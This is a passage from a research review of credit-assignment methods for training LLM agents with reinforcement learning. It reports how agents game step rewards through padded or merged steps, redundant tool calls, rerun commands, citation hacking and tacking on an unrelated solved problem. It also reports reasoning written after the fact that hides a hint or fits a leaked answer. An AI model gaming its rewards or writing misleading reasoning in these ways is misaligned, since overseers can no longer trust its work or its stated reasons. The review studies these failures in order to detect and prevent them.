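n is the number of attempts with that action. B's result falls from 1 to 0.917, while A's rises only slightly, from 0.857 to 0.861. The second correction multiplies the step credit by a weight. This weight depends mainly on the share of the variation in results that comes from the choice of action. In this example that share is only 2%, because nearly all the variation is between attempts that took the same action, A.

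Under ECPO's basic formulas, B's credit drops from 0.38 to about 0.03. Almost all of this drop comes from the second correction, because ECPO rescales the differences between actions after making the first. In training, though, the two corrections helped about equally. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, success on ALFWorld was 87.5% under GiGPO, 89.8% with the first correction alone, 89.6% with the second alone and 92.7% with both. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method gained only 1.1 points.

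### Putting the credit on the wrong steps

If a method works because it credits the right steps, it should do worse when the same amounts of credit go to other steps. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this test the shuffled control and applies it to τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the shop's final database with the correct one.

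They collected one batch of runs from Qwen3-14B and gave each run an advantage based on how many of the required database changes it made. They then trained separate copies of the model on this same batch, with a single policy update each. The copies differed in how they divided a run's advantage among its turns:

- **Even:** Every turn gets the run's advantage, as under GRPO.
- **Progress:** The advantage goes only to turns that brought the database closer to the correct state.
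- **Shuffled:** The shares are the same as under "progress", but they go to random turns.

The results show the average share of required database fields that each copy got right on new tasks.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Even credit | 0.563 |
| Credit on progress turns | 0.510 |
| Credit on random turns | 0.513 |

Putting the credit on progress turns did no better than putting it on random turns, and both did worse than spreading it evenly. The comparison between progress and random turns is imprecise (the interval for the difference is −0.07 to +0.10). But Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on a second benchmark, BFCL V3, where task success was 3.6 percentage points lower with credit on progress turns than with even credit, and 3.4 points lower with credit on random turns.

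Their explanation is that success takes a chain of 5 to 8 tool calls. To exchange an item, the agent has to find the customer, retrieve the order and look up the replacement before it can enter the exchange. Only entering the exchange changes the database, so in 98% of runs a single turn received all the progress credit. Yet in every successful run they checked, that final call used identifiers that earlier calls had returned. Rewarding only the exchange is like crediting the agent in the worked example for writing the answer but not for the lookup.

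An experiment by Zhou and colleagues also supports this explanation. Using an 8-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, they kept the total credit per run constant and varied how many turns shared it. Compared with sharing the credit among all turns, putting it on one turn lowered performance by 4.8 points, and putting it on about three turns lowered it by 1.7 points. Sharing it among all the tool calls made no clear difference.

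The problem also matches the earlier warning about using only a step's own score. When Zhou and colleagues gave each turn some credit for the progress that came after it, the deficit disappeared, but they tested this with only five training runs, on a different model.

Limiting the experiment to one update keeps the comparison fair, because after that each copy would collect its own runs and train on different data. But the experiment therefore can't show what happens over a full training run, including whether an agent trained with even credit accumulates useless steps. The progress rule is also much cruder than a good hindsight score or judge. In a toy simulation, focused credit did beat even credit once the checker detected about 80% of the steps that mattered.

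In full training runs, where credit is placed does seem to matter. When Huang and colleagues shuffled their evidence score among searches, it lost about two thirds of its benefit. They also shuffled a simpler score that only checks whether a retrieved document contains the answer. This lowered the average answer score from 53.5 to 50.4, slightly below the 51.3 from training on outcomes alone. Their method adds search credit to the ordinary advantage, so every part of the run still receives some credit. This may explain why good targeting helped there and not in τ²-bench.

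### Better results without better explanations

A score can help assign credit even if it doesn't measure what caused success. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces GACA, which calculates how improbable the words of each step were compared with the rest of the run. The more improbable the words, the more GACA relies on GiGPO's comparison between steps and the less it relies on the result of the whole run.

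With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA reached 96.9% success on ALFWorld. Shuffling the surprise scores within each run cut this to 88.5%, and the best fixed mixture of the two kinds of credit reached 93.1%. GACA's main result comes from one training run, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, but the 8-point drop from shuffling suggests that it mattered which steps received which scores.

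The surprise score tracks how undecided the agent was. At turns with higher scores, two fresh samples from the policy gave different actions 17.9% of the time, compared with 10.4% at turns with lower scores. Turns where the agent is undecided are sensible places to compare actions, whether or not the action taken in this run made a difference.

HCAPO gives more credit to predictable steps, while GACA gives step-level results more weight at surprising ones. Both report large gains over GRPO on ALFWorld. The two methods use predictability differently, so these results don't contradict each other, but the results do show why a higher success rate is weak evidence that a score has found the steps that mattered. The gain may instead come from a discount, steadier updates or better coverage of the run.

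### Steps that resemble useful ones

A score that tracks causes only loosely must also track something else. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a learned score that estimates the probability that a step made progress in ALFWorld. In groups where all eight attempts failed, the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object in about a fifth of the steps. These steps made up nearly all of the tenth of steps with the most credit.

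Exploratory steps often help an agent make progress in a household task. In two published examples, the agent trained on this score finished in nine steps, while agents trained with GRPO and GiGPO used all fifty. But opening an irrelevant cupboard looks much like opening the right one, so an agent might also earn credit for exploration that only appears useful.

The danger is greatest when the useful version of a step isn't always available. Suppose an agent is unsure of a fact, and a real check would raise its chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9. The judge can't distinguish real checks from empty ones, so it adds 0.1 to the credit of anything that reads like a check. Compared with answering at once, a real check gets 0.2 more credit (0.1 for its effect and 0.1 from the judge) and an empty check gets 0.1 more, so the agent has good reason to prefer the real check. But once it has confirmed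 the fact, no real check can help, and an empty one still gets 0.1 more credit than answering.

If most checks are real before training, this judge's grades will match replay fairly well. Training then adds empty checks where real ones wouldn't help, and the agreement falls. Zhang measured agreement on runs from a policy that hadn't been trained on the scores, so even a strong correlation there wouldn't guarantee that a score stays accurate once an agent learns from it.

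## Do agents learn steps that only look useful?

In some training runs, agents do learn steps that only look useful. The clearest cases come from experiments in which a language model graded every step. Agents learned to make more tool calls, repeat commands or split their work into trivial pieces, which raised their step grades while their results got worse or improved less than they could have. Developers have found fixes for most of these cases, but many fixes block only the trick they were designed for. Agents whose training never rewarded individual steps also take useless ones, so a useless step doesn't prove that a step score caused it.

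### Tool calls that may not matter

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe a failure they call tool-call hacking. The agent earns a high reward by making well-formed tool calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They expect such an agent to fall back on a single tool or a fixed pattern of calls, and to keep the same reasoning and answer when the tools' results are changed.

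They looked for both in DeepResearcher, an earlier search agent rewarded only for correct formatting and correct answers. When they trained a version with a third tool, 94.6% of its calls were web searches and only 3.2% opened a web page. The agent had settled on one tool, but it may still have depended on the search results.

The second symptom would be stronger evidence. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content", DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to its next check, much like the agent in the worked example. The researchers show one such step and say that the pattern held across queries, but they don't report how often it occurred.

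DeepResearcher received no credit for individual steps, so its behavior isn't evidence that step scores cause tool calls that only look useful. If anything, it shows that agents can learn to make such calls without step scores. *Proof-of-Use* uses step rewards to discourage them.

### What the Proof-of-Use rewards teach

The remedy gives every retrieved document an ID. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the IDs of the documents it means to use. The reward for a run is the average of three parts:

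1. **Citations.** Each step after the first earns +1 if its label and citations are valid and agree with each other, and −1 otherwise. The run receives the average over these steps.
2. **Perturbation.** The method picks one step and changes its documents. If the agent called them helpful, unrelated text replaces the cited ones, and the reward is the fall in the model's probability of calling them helpful. If the agent called them unhelpful, the method plants a passage that looks relevant, and the reward is the rise in that probability.
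3. **The answer.** Early in training, this part mostly measures how well the cited documents support the answer, according to an LLM judge. As accuracy improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained agent scored 67.4%, compared with 60.2% for DeepResearcher with the same tools. It was also less distracted by an irrelevant tool, which lowered its score on a set of biomedical questions from 45.6 to 43.9 and DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8. Ma and colleagues had first trained their agent to imitate runs by GPT-5, which gave it an advantage. But imitation alone averaged only 41.9% on the seven benchmarks, so the rewards added a lot.

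They also tried changing parts of the reward. Perturbing two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. Without the reward for supported answers, training was unstable and often collapsed. Using a fixed mixture of support and correctness slowed learning. They present these results as training curves, which makes the size of each effect hard to judge.

The perturbation test checks only whether the "helpful" label depends on the documents, not whether the answer does. In the worked example, the web search returns a fact the agent already has. The agent could call the result helpful and cite it. If unrelated text replaced the result, the agent would stop calling it helpful, so the search would earn full marks even though the answer would have been the same without the search. The useless check could also earn full marks if the agent honestly labelled its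 result unhelpful. These rewards therefore discourage overstating a step more than they discourage taking it. Search-G1's reliance test comes closer to detecting searches that only look useful, because it checks whether the final answer would change.

The scheme has some protection against padding because the citation reward is an average, so ten well-labelled searches earn no more than one. But the scheme gives an agent a strong reason to search at least once. Late in training, a correct answer without any tool call earns about 1/3, because the citation and perturbation parts are both zero. If the agent first runs a search it doesn't need and labels the result properly, it can earn up to 1.

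### Better step grades, worse films

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of training with and without step grades. Zhao, Cao and Hu trained copies of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to edit film trailers. The tasks were choosing shots, ordering them, cutting them to length, and a longer task called Fine Cut, which involves sound and transitions.

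One copy learned with GRPO from the quality of the finished work alone. For two other copies, Gemini 3.8 Flash also graded every turn. The method normalized each grade against the grades for the same turn in other attempts at the task, then added the result to the GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.5. The weight stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates in one of these copies and fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 in the other.

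With the fixed weight, the process reward (the reward for intermediate steps) kept rising, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The table compares the final models on new films.

| | Before training | Outcome only | Step grades, fixed weight | Step grades, faded out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
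| Tool calls per run | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Runs that hit a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Turns with a self-correction phrase | 17.7% | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

The fixed-weight agent made more than three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent, and 44.1% of its runs hit a limit. Late in training, it often kept gathering evidence and never submitted a result. When choosing shots, it scored 0.482, about what an agent would get by selecting every available shot (0.478).

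Zhao and colleagues suggest that the step grades encouraged habits that helped at first, such as inspecting the footage, but that the agent then overdid them. This was probably partly because each grade counted only towards its own turn, so another careful look at the footage could earn credit even if it used up turns the agent needed later. Only the outcome reward reflected the lost turns. This is the weakness described earlier of using only a step's own score.

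The fixed-weight agent beat the outcome-only agent on Fine Cut, so at least some of its extra calls were useful. Nobody removed individual calls to find out which ones mattered. On the other three tasks, it did worse than the outcome-only agent, so the extra calls as a whole brought no net benefit there.

Fading out the grades gave the best overall score, with most of the gain on Fine Cut. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade them after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. A developer with a new task would have to find the right moment, perhaps by watching for the outcome reward to stall. The scores average four evaluations of each final model, so they don't show how much results might vary between training runs.

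After 20 updates without step grades, the agent still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent. It also used self-correction phrases more often than any other copy, though the measure counts these phrases whether or not the correction was valid. The two agents scored almost the same on the three shorter tasks, 0.568 and 0.559. The extra calls may have been concentrated in Fine Cut, where they could have helped. But outcome rewards alone would also leave some useless habits in place.

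### Splitting steps and merging them

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. Its reward came from a process reward model, which is trained to grade the steps of a solution. This one marked each step as correct or incorrect and then judged the whole solution. The model being trained used no tools, but an agent could easily copy the tricks it learned.

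One scheme based 60% of the reward on the verdict and 40% on the share of steps marked correct. The model learned to break simple arithmetic into more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at training step 80 but took 39 steps by training step 270.

In a 19-step solution with one mistake, 94.7% of the steps are correct. If the model pads the solution to 39 steps and still makes only one mistake, the share rises to 97.4%. That increases the reward by only about 0.01, but GRPO can magnify the difference when every attempt at a problem gets the same verdict. The scheme that rewards this share had the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

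Another scheme gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, then subtracted the average reward over all steps from all attempts. This had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

For example, suppose one correct solution has a single step that earns 1 and another has ten steps that earn 0.1 each, so both total 1. The average over all 11 steps is 2/11, or about 0.18. Subtracting that average from each step leaves the one-step solution with a total of +0.82 and the ten-step solution with −0.82. *Stop Summation* found the same collapse with a baseline at each step.

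A third scheme used the grades as a filter. In a successful solution, only the steps marked correct received credit, and in a failed solution, only the steps marked incorrect received blame. Solutions kept getting longer, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to the lack of a penalty on the number of steps. The reward model found few mistakes in very long ones, so the filter had almost no effect. Filtering was still their most accurate scheme, averaging 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when they used only the verdict and 38% when they trained on the correct answers.

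The worst failure happened when the reward was only the reward model's verdict. The model attempted the problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the added problem and gave the solution full marks. With the two reward models that checked solutions step by step, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. A reward model that gave only a verdict did not fail until about training step 400, so grading every solution step did not prevent the failure.

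The program prevented this trick by giving no reward unless the solution had exactly one answer, one boxed expression and no text after the answer. With this rule, training on the best reward model's verdicts produced an average accuracy of 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the correct answers.

### Counting only the worst step

*Stop Summation* argues that adding up step scores leads a model to produce high-scoring steps whether or not they help solve the problem, so its method, PURE, counts only the lowest score.

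Suppose a solution has two sound steps that score 0.9 each and a faulty one that scores 0.1. The model then adds five trivial steps, each scoring 0.9:

| Way of combining scores | Original solution | With five trivial steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The padding more than triples the sum and raises the average, but the minimum stays at 0.1 until the model fixes the faulty step. Using the minimum would therefore remove the reward for the padding in *ScalePRM*.

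The model might still merge steps. Suppose a judge wrongly gives a low score to one sound step in ten. A correct solution written as a single step would avoid a low score 90% of the time, while the same solution in ten steps would avoid one only 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power).

### Commands that do nothing

In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software. Each agent first writes a plan with several stages, and each stage has conditions to meet. Programs check some of these conditions and an LLM judge checks the rest. A stage gets +1 if it meets its conditions and −1 if it doesn't.

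Wang and colleagues saw that an agent could satisfy the judge with steps that only look useful. For example, when a stage calls for repeatedly fixing and retesting code, the agent might rerun the same test without changing anything. They added a program that detects repeated commands, commands that have no effect and similar patterns. A step that triggers it gets a reward of −1 or lower, even in a successful run. Steps that don't trigger it get no bonus, so an agent can't collect reward by taking many harmless steps.

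A 9-billion-parameter model was trained for 30 updates with and without the penalty. The agent trained without it repeated commands 66.8% more than the untrained model and made 18.7% more tool calls than the agent trained with the penalty. It printed text to the screen, reread the same files and ran placeholder commands. It solved 49.4% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.0% for the agent trained with the penalty.

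The agent trained with the penalty showed almost none of the penalized behaviour. That is weak evidence on its own, because the same program counted the useless commands and penalized them in training, and the agent might have learned rituals that the program doesn't detect. The difference of 6.6 percentage points in solved issues is more convincing. The agent trained without the penalty still improved on its starting rate of 44.0%, so the rituals reduced its improvement but didn't eliminate it.

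Stage rewards changed a successful run's reward of +1 by at most 0.5 and a failed run's reward of −1 by at most 0.2, so steps that only looked useful could not make a failed run score higher than a successful one. But the method used stage rewards only when every attempt at a task failed or at least 75% succeeded, because outcome rewards are a less reliable guide in those cases.

When every attempt fails, the judged stages account for nearly all the differences in reward between attempts. Suppose half the steps at a stage come from attempts that met its conditions and have a reward of −0.8, while the other half come from attempts that didn't and have a reward of −1.2. Normalization turns these rewards into +1 and −1, the same values that success and failure would get in an evenly divided group. So on the hardest tasks, an agent can gain as much by satisfying the judge as it would by solving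 an easier task.

A fixed list of bad patterns also has limits. It can penalize sensible repetition, such as rerunning an unreliable test, and it would miss the check in the worked example if the agent used a different command each time.

### Paying for evidence only when the answer is right

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward search agents for documenting their work. A language model splits each training question into single facts that the agent should establish. A fact counts if the agent names the people or things involved, cites pages that support the fact, and connects it to the final answer through other supported facts. A correct answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on the share of facts that count, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

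They tested this design with a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives average accuracy on four search benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Evidence reward for correct answers | 36.6% |
| The same, but facts need not connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| Evidence reward for all runs, including wrong ones | 27.1% |

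Rewarding evidence in every run worked worse than not rewarding it. Early in training, many runs exceed a length limit and receive zero, which lowers the average reward that GRPO subtracts from each run's reward. Suppose one of eight runs finds the right answer with full evidence and receives 1.0. Three reach a wrong answer with good evidence and receive 0.3 each, and four run too long and receive zero. The average is 0.24, so the three wrong answers are above average and training reinforces them. If only correct answers can receive the evidence reward, those three receive zero and fall below the average.

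Without the connection requirement, agents learned a different trick, which was to find people or things that fitted one of the facts but had nothing to do with the answer. This is close to a decorative step, since the research looks relevant and the citation may be accurate.

Rewarding only successful runs doesn't remove the incentive to add steps that only look useful when a run is likely to succeed anyway. If a successful run received an extra 0.1 for containing a check, the agent in the worked example would gain 0.09 on average by adding a check after the lookup. *Chaining the Evidence* limits this problem by counting each fact only once, so a second search for the same fact would add no reward.

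An agent could also cite every page it finds and leave the judge to pick out the useful ones. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by considering at most 20 cited pages. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, call it "citation hacking" and subtract a penalty for irrelevant citations. Neither paper reports how common citation hacking would be without these measures.

The penalty for irrelevant citations in *To Answer or to Abstain* may be too weak. After normalization, the weights are 3 for covering the necessary evidence, 2 for a correct answer, and −1 for irrelevant citations. An agent unsure which documents matter could therefore gain by citing too many, if this raised its coverage enough.

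The same paper shows that even a small reward can dominate training when it is easy to earn. Declining to answer earned a fixed reward of 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer. A model without earlier training on search examples learned to decline 99.9% of the time. If every attempt to answer a hard question fails, declining earns the highest reward in the group, and GRPO magnifies the difference. Declining is an outcome rather than an intermediate step, but training could reinforce an empty check in the same way if the check earned a small bonus whenever the agent failed.

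### Useless steps without step rewards

Agents can take useless steps even if they were never trained on step scores. There is no evidence that such training caused the removable tool calls that Ye and colleagues counted, and DeepResearcher's reward covered only formatting and answers. Counting useless steps in a trained agent therefore can't show what caused them.

Comparisons between training methods are better evidence. In the video experiment, outcome-only training reduced tool calls from 61.4 to 52.2 per run. Adding fixed step grades to the same training raised them to 165.8. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, the agent trained without the penalty repeated itself more than it had before training. In both cases, the rewards almost certainly caused the change.

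More steps can also be a good sign. In *Chaining the Evidence*, agents rewarded only for correct answers began to take shortcuts, and tended to find an answer using part of the question without checking the other conditions. On questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents could finish, the average number of supported facts connected to the answer fell from 4.5 out of about 10 before reinforcement learning to 4.0 afterwards. With the evidence reward, it rose to 5.2. The agents also made more tool calls as training went on, and their accuracy improved, so at least some of the extra checking was real.

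These experiments used judges, process reward models or rewards for citations, and none trained an agent on hindsight ratios or Shapley values. Zhao and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other methods, such as GiGPO. HCAPO's shorter runs on WebShop are mild evidence against padding, but its discount may be why they are shorter.

For any of these methods, counting steps can't show whether agents have learned steps that only look useful, because a short run can contain such a step and a long run may need all of its steps. A more direct test would use executed replay on runs from before and after training to check whether the share of steps that don't affect the result had grown. Researchers would also need a control agent trained only on outcomes, since agents can learn useless steps that way too.

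## Post-hoc justification in trained models

The check in the worked example is post-hoc justification only if the agent had settled on its answer before writing the check. Executed replay can't show whether it had, because the chance of success stays at 0.9 either way.

Researchers have found post-hoc justification in many models, including some whose training rewarded only final answers, so it can arise without step scores.

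### Four ways to detect it

- **Perturbing steps.** Researchers change a number or delete a sentence in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model didn't depend on that text. It may still have done the work that the text describes, or found the same information elsewhere.
- **Cutting the reasoning short.** Researchers stop the model partway and make it answer at once. This shows how early the model could have given its final answer, but not whether it had stopped considering others.
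- **Reading internal activations.** Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the network's internal activity before the reasoning begins. An accurate probe shows that information about the answer is already there. To show that this information affects the answer, they also have to alter the activity and see whether the answer changes, which is called steering.
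- **Planting hints.** Researchers put a clue in the question and compare the answers that different clues produce. If the answer follows the clue and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. This is the most direct evidence, but it covers only questions with a planted clue.

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, take cutting to its limit and remove the reasoning altogether. If p₁ is the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning, and p₀ is the probability of the same answer when they tell the model not to think, then

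necessity = (log p₁ − log p₀) / −(log p₁ + log p₀)

The score is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference, and it approaches 1 if the model would almost never give the answer without it. Reasoning that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.88. But the formula is very sensitive when the model is already confident, so a rise from 0.97 to 0.99 scores 0.50, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 scores only 0.40. So a high score doesn't always mean that the model needed its reasoning.

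### The True-Thinking Score

The perturbation test that Zhao and colleagues use to identify decorative steps produces a True-Thinking Score. They cut the reasoning off right after a step, ask for the final result, and record the model's confidence in the answer it gave after its full reasoning. The score combines two differences in this confidence:

necessity = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

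sufficiency = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| )

The formula uses absolute values because a model can also rely on a step that misleads it.

The sufficiency test can detect backup steps, which deletion misses. In the worked example, altering the search result changes nothing while the lookup's result is intact, so the search's necessity is 0. If the lookup's result is wrong, the model's confidence in the right answer might be 0.5 with the search result intact and 0.1 with it altered too. The search's sufficiency is then 0.4 and its score is 0.2, so it counts as a step the model can use.

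On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps scored 0.005 or less, about half the share for Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues give a full breakdown for only one smaller model, in which large effects were rare. On a harder set of problems, its average score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some checked earlier work.

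A low score may mean that a step was redundant, not that the model wrote it for show. The tests alter the reasoning but leave the question intact, so a model that can work out the answer from the question may ignore every altered number. With the earlier steps altered, its confidence in the original answer might be 0.95 whether or not the step being scored is intact. In another case, the altered steps might lead the model to a wrong answer even when a later step contains a correct check. Its confidence in the original answer might then be 0.05 whether or not the check is intact. The difference in confidence is zero in both cases, but only in the second did the model ignore a check it needed.

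Zhao and colleagues found cases where models ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer. They corrected up to about 51% of those answers by steering the model towards the activity typical of high-scoring steps. The checks therefore contained usable information that the models had ignored, which is better evidence of checking for show than a low score alone. For low-scoring calculations, Zhao and colleagues say only that they may be "redundant or post-hoc".

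Models can do without many of the low-scoring steps. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and asked it for the answer again. They also trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions. Its average reasoning on MATH fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, while its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper reports the reduction as 66%, which appears to be the share of tokens that remained.

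Zhao and colleagues suggest that the True-Thinking Score could serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, but a policy could probably manipulate it. Suppose the check in the worked example ends by restating the answer. When the researchers alter the earlier steps, the original answer may remain only in the check, and the model may copy it from there. If the model's confidence in that answer is 0.6 with the check intact and 0.1 with the check altered, the check scores 0.25, fifty times the threshold for a decorative step. An agent could get credit for almost any step by repeating its answer there.

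### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on yes-or-no questions. They trained probes on the models' activity at the last token before the reasoning. The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. The table also shows how often the models changed a correct answer when the researchers removed the reasoning or replaced it with misleading reasoning. Ranges cover the five models.

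| Task | Average accuracy gain from reasoning, in points | AUC of the probe | Answers changed without reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Judging claims about sports | 9.4 | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

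The probes worked best on the tasks where reasoning helped least. On those tasks, the models had usually computed their answer before they began reasoning, and much of the reasoning was post-hoc. But on the anachronism questions, misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers, even though the probes could predict the answers almost perfectly.

Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer. This changed answers more often than steering equally hard in random directions, especially in the larger models. In one case, a model had correctly rejected a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw. After steering, its output described Messi as a basketball player, and its reasoning supported the new answer.

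In a sample of 200 changed answers, an LLM judge found only 47 in which the model's reasoning led logically from false claims to the wrong answer. In another 40, the claims were true but didn't support the answer, and in 108 they were false and didn't support it. When the judge sorted the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through the model's earlier belief.

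The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to think at length before answering. Probes on it reached an AUC above 0.9 only on the anachronism questions, and steering changed its answers barely more often than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models mostly work out the answer in their written reasoning. The steering method may also be poorly suited to this model.

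Steering has also worked on other reasoning models, in experiments closer to agent training. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool. On two benchmarks, probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models. Steering at the strongest setting changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether it pushed toward or away from calling the tool. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none.

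The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", the only available tool was for setting the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it identified the same mismatch but reasoned that the user must want this tool anyway, and set the volume to 100. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned first. On one benchmark, steering led it to make 62% of the tool calls it would otherwise have skipped when it reasoned first, compared with 29% without reasoning.

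An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model had already decided. When the prompt makes the right choice obvious, as in the "Baby Shark" request, an observer could predict what a careful model will choose after thinking. Esakkiraja and colleagues' probes gave the same prediction before the reasoning and at its end in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early prediction may have been wrong.

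### Easy questions and confident guesses

Post-hoc reasoning in large models seems to depend on how hard the question is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On easy, recall-based questions, probes could identify the final answer long before a model reading the text could. On graduate-level science questions, more of the reasoning was genuine. Stopping once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones, with similar accuracy.

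The two models backtracked or announced a sudden insight almost only in responses where the probes also showed a large change in belief. A phrase like "wait, let me check" may therefore reflect real doubt, at least in these models. That might not hold for an agent whose training rewarded such phrases.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the answer after each reasoning step in several families of models. The models usually went through a few candidate answers before one became highly probable, often in a single step. Later steps left its probability unchanged. If agents show the same pattern, IGPO would give these later steps almost no credit, provided it doesn't normalize the scores turn by turn.

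A model's confidence in its first answer also seems to affect the reasoning it writes. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared the answers models gave directly with those they gave after reasoning. When Mistral-7B was confident in its direct answer to a common-sense question, it wrote shorter reasoning, spent more of it explaining the favoured answer, and gave fewer reasons against the others. These are correlations, and confident answers may need less explanation. Reasoning slightly lowered the model's accuracy on the common-sense questions, from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra problems.

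### Reasons that leave out a cause

Cox and colleagues describe work by Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who put hints into benchmark questions and checked whether reasoning models that used a hint said so. The models did so in less than 20% of cases. An equivalent test for the worked example would put a wrong date in the agent's instructions and check whether the agent uses it and then says it came from the database.

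Post-hoc justification also appears without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models tended to answer "yes" to both questions or "no" to both, and wrote reasoning to support each answer. Someone who read only one of the two answers would have no reason to suspect the bias.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced which internal features of a Claude model produced its output. Cox and colleagues report that Lindsey's team found a case in which the model took its answer from the prompt rather than from the reasoning it had written. This comes closer to showing the mechanism than the other tests do, but a single case can't show how common the behavior is.

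Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for a broader problem in frontier models' solutions to difficult science questions: correct answers reached by a shortcut, such as guessing an answer and checking only that it fitted. An LLM judge flagged 8.2% to 44.1% of correct answers, depending on the model. The judge agreed with human experts on about 75% of 300 solutions and caught 61% of the shortcuts that the experts found, so the true shares may be higher.

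Many of these shortcuts weren't post-hoc justification. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product, so it estimated their size and tested nearby numbers. Its stated reasoning included these steps, and they produced the answer. The guesses that models checked afterwards are closer to post-hoc justification, because the answer came before the reasons for it.

### Training on outcomes alone

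Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, compared matched training runs with and without a loophole. In one experiment, they trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. For one copy, each question included its correct answer disguised as a problem ID. That copy learned to use the ID and failed when the researchers removed or changed it.

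The model's reasoning still looked like an attempt to solve the problem. In one published example, the problem is to count the ways to arrange seven books, and the model writes that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is actually 96, but 48 is the correct answer, which the prompt had revealed. The model seems to have written the calculation to fit that answer.

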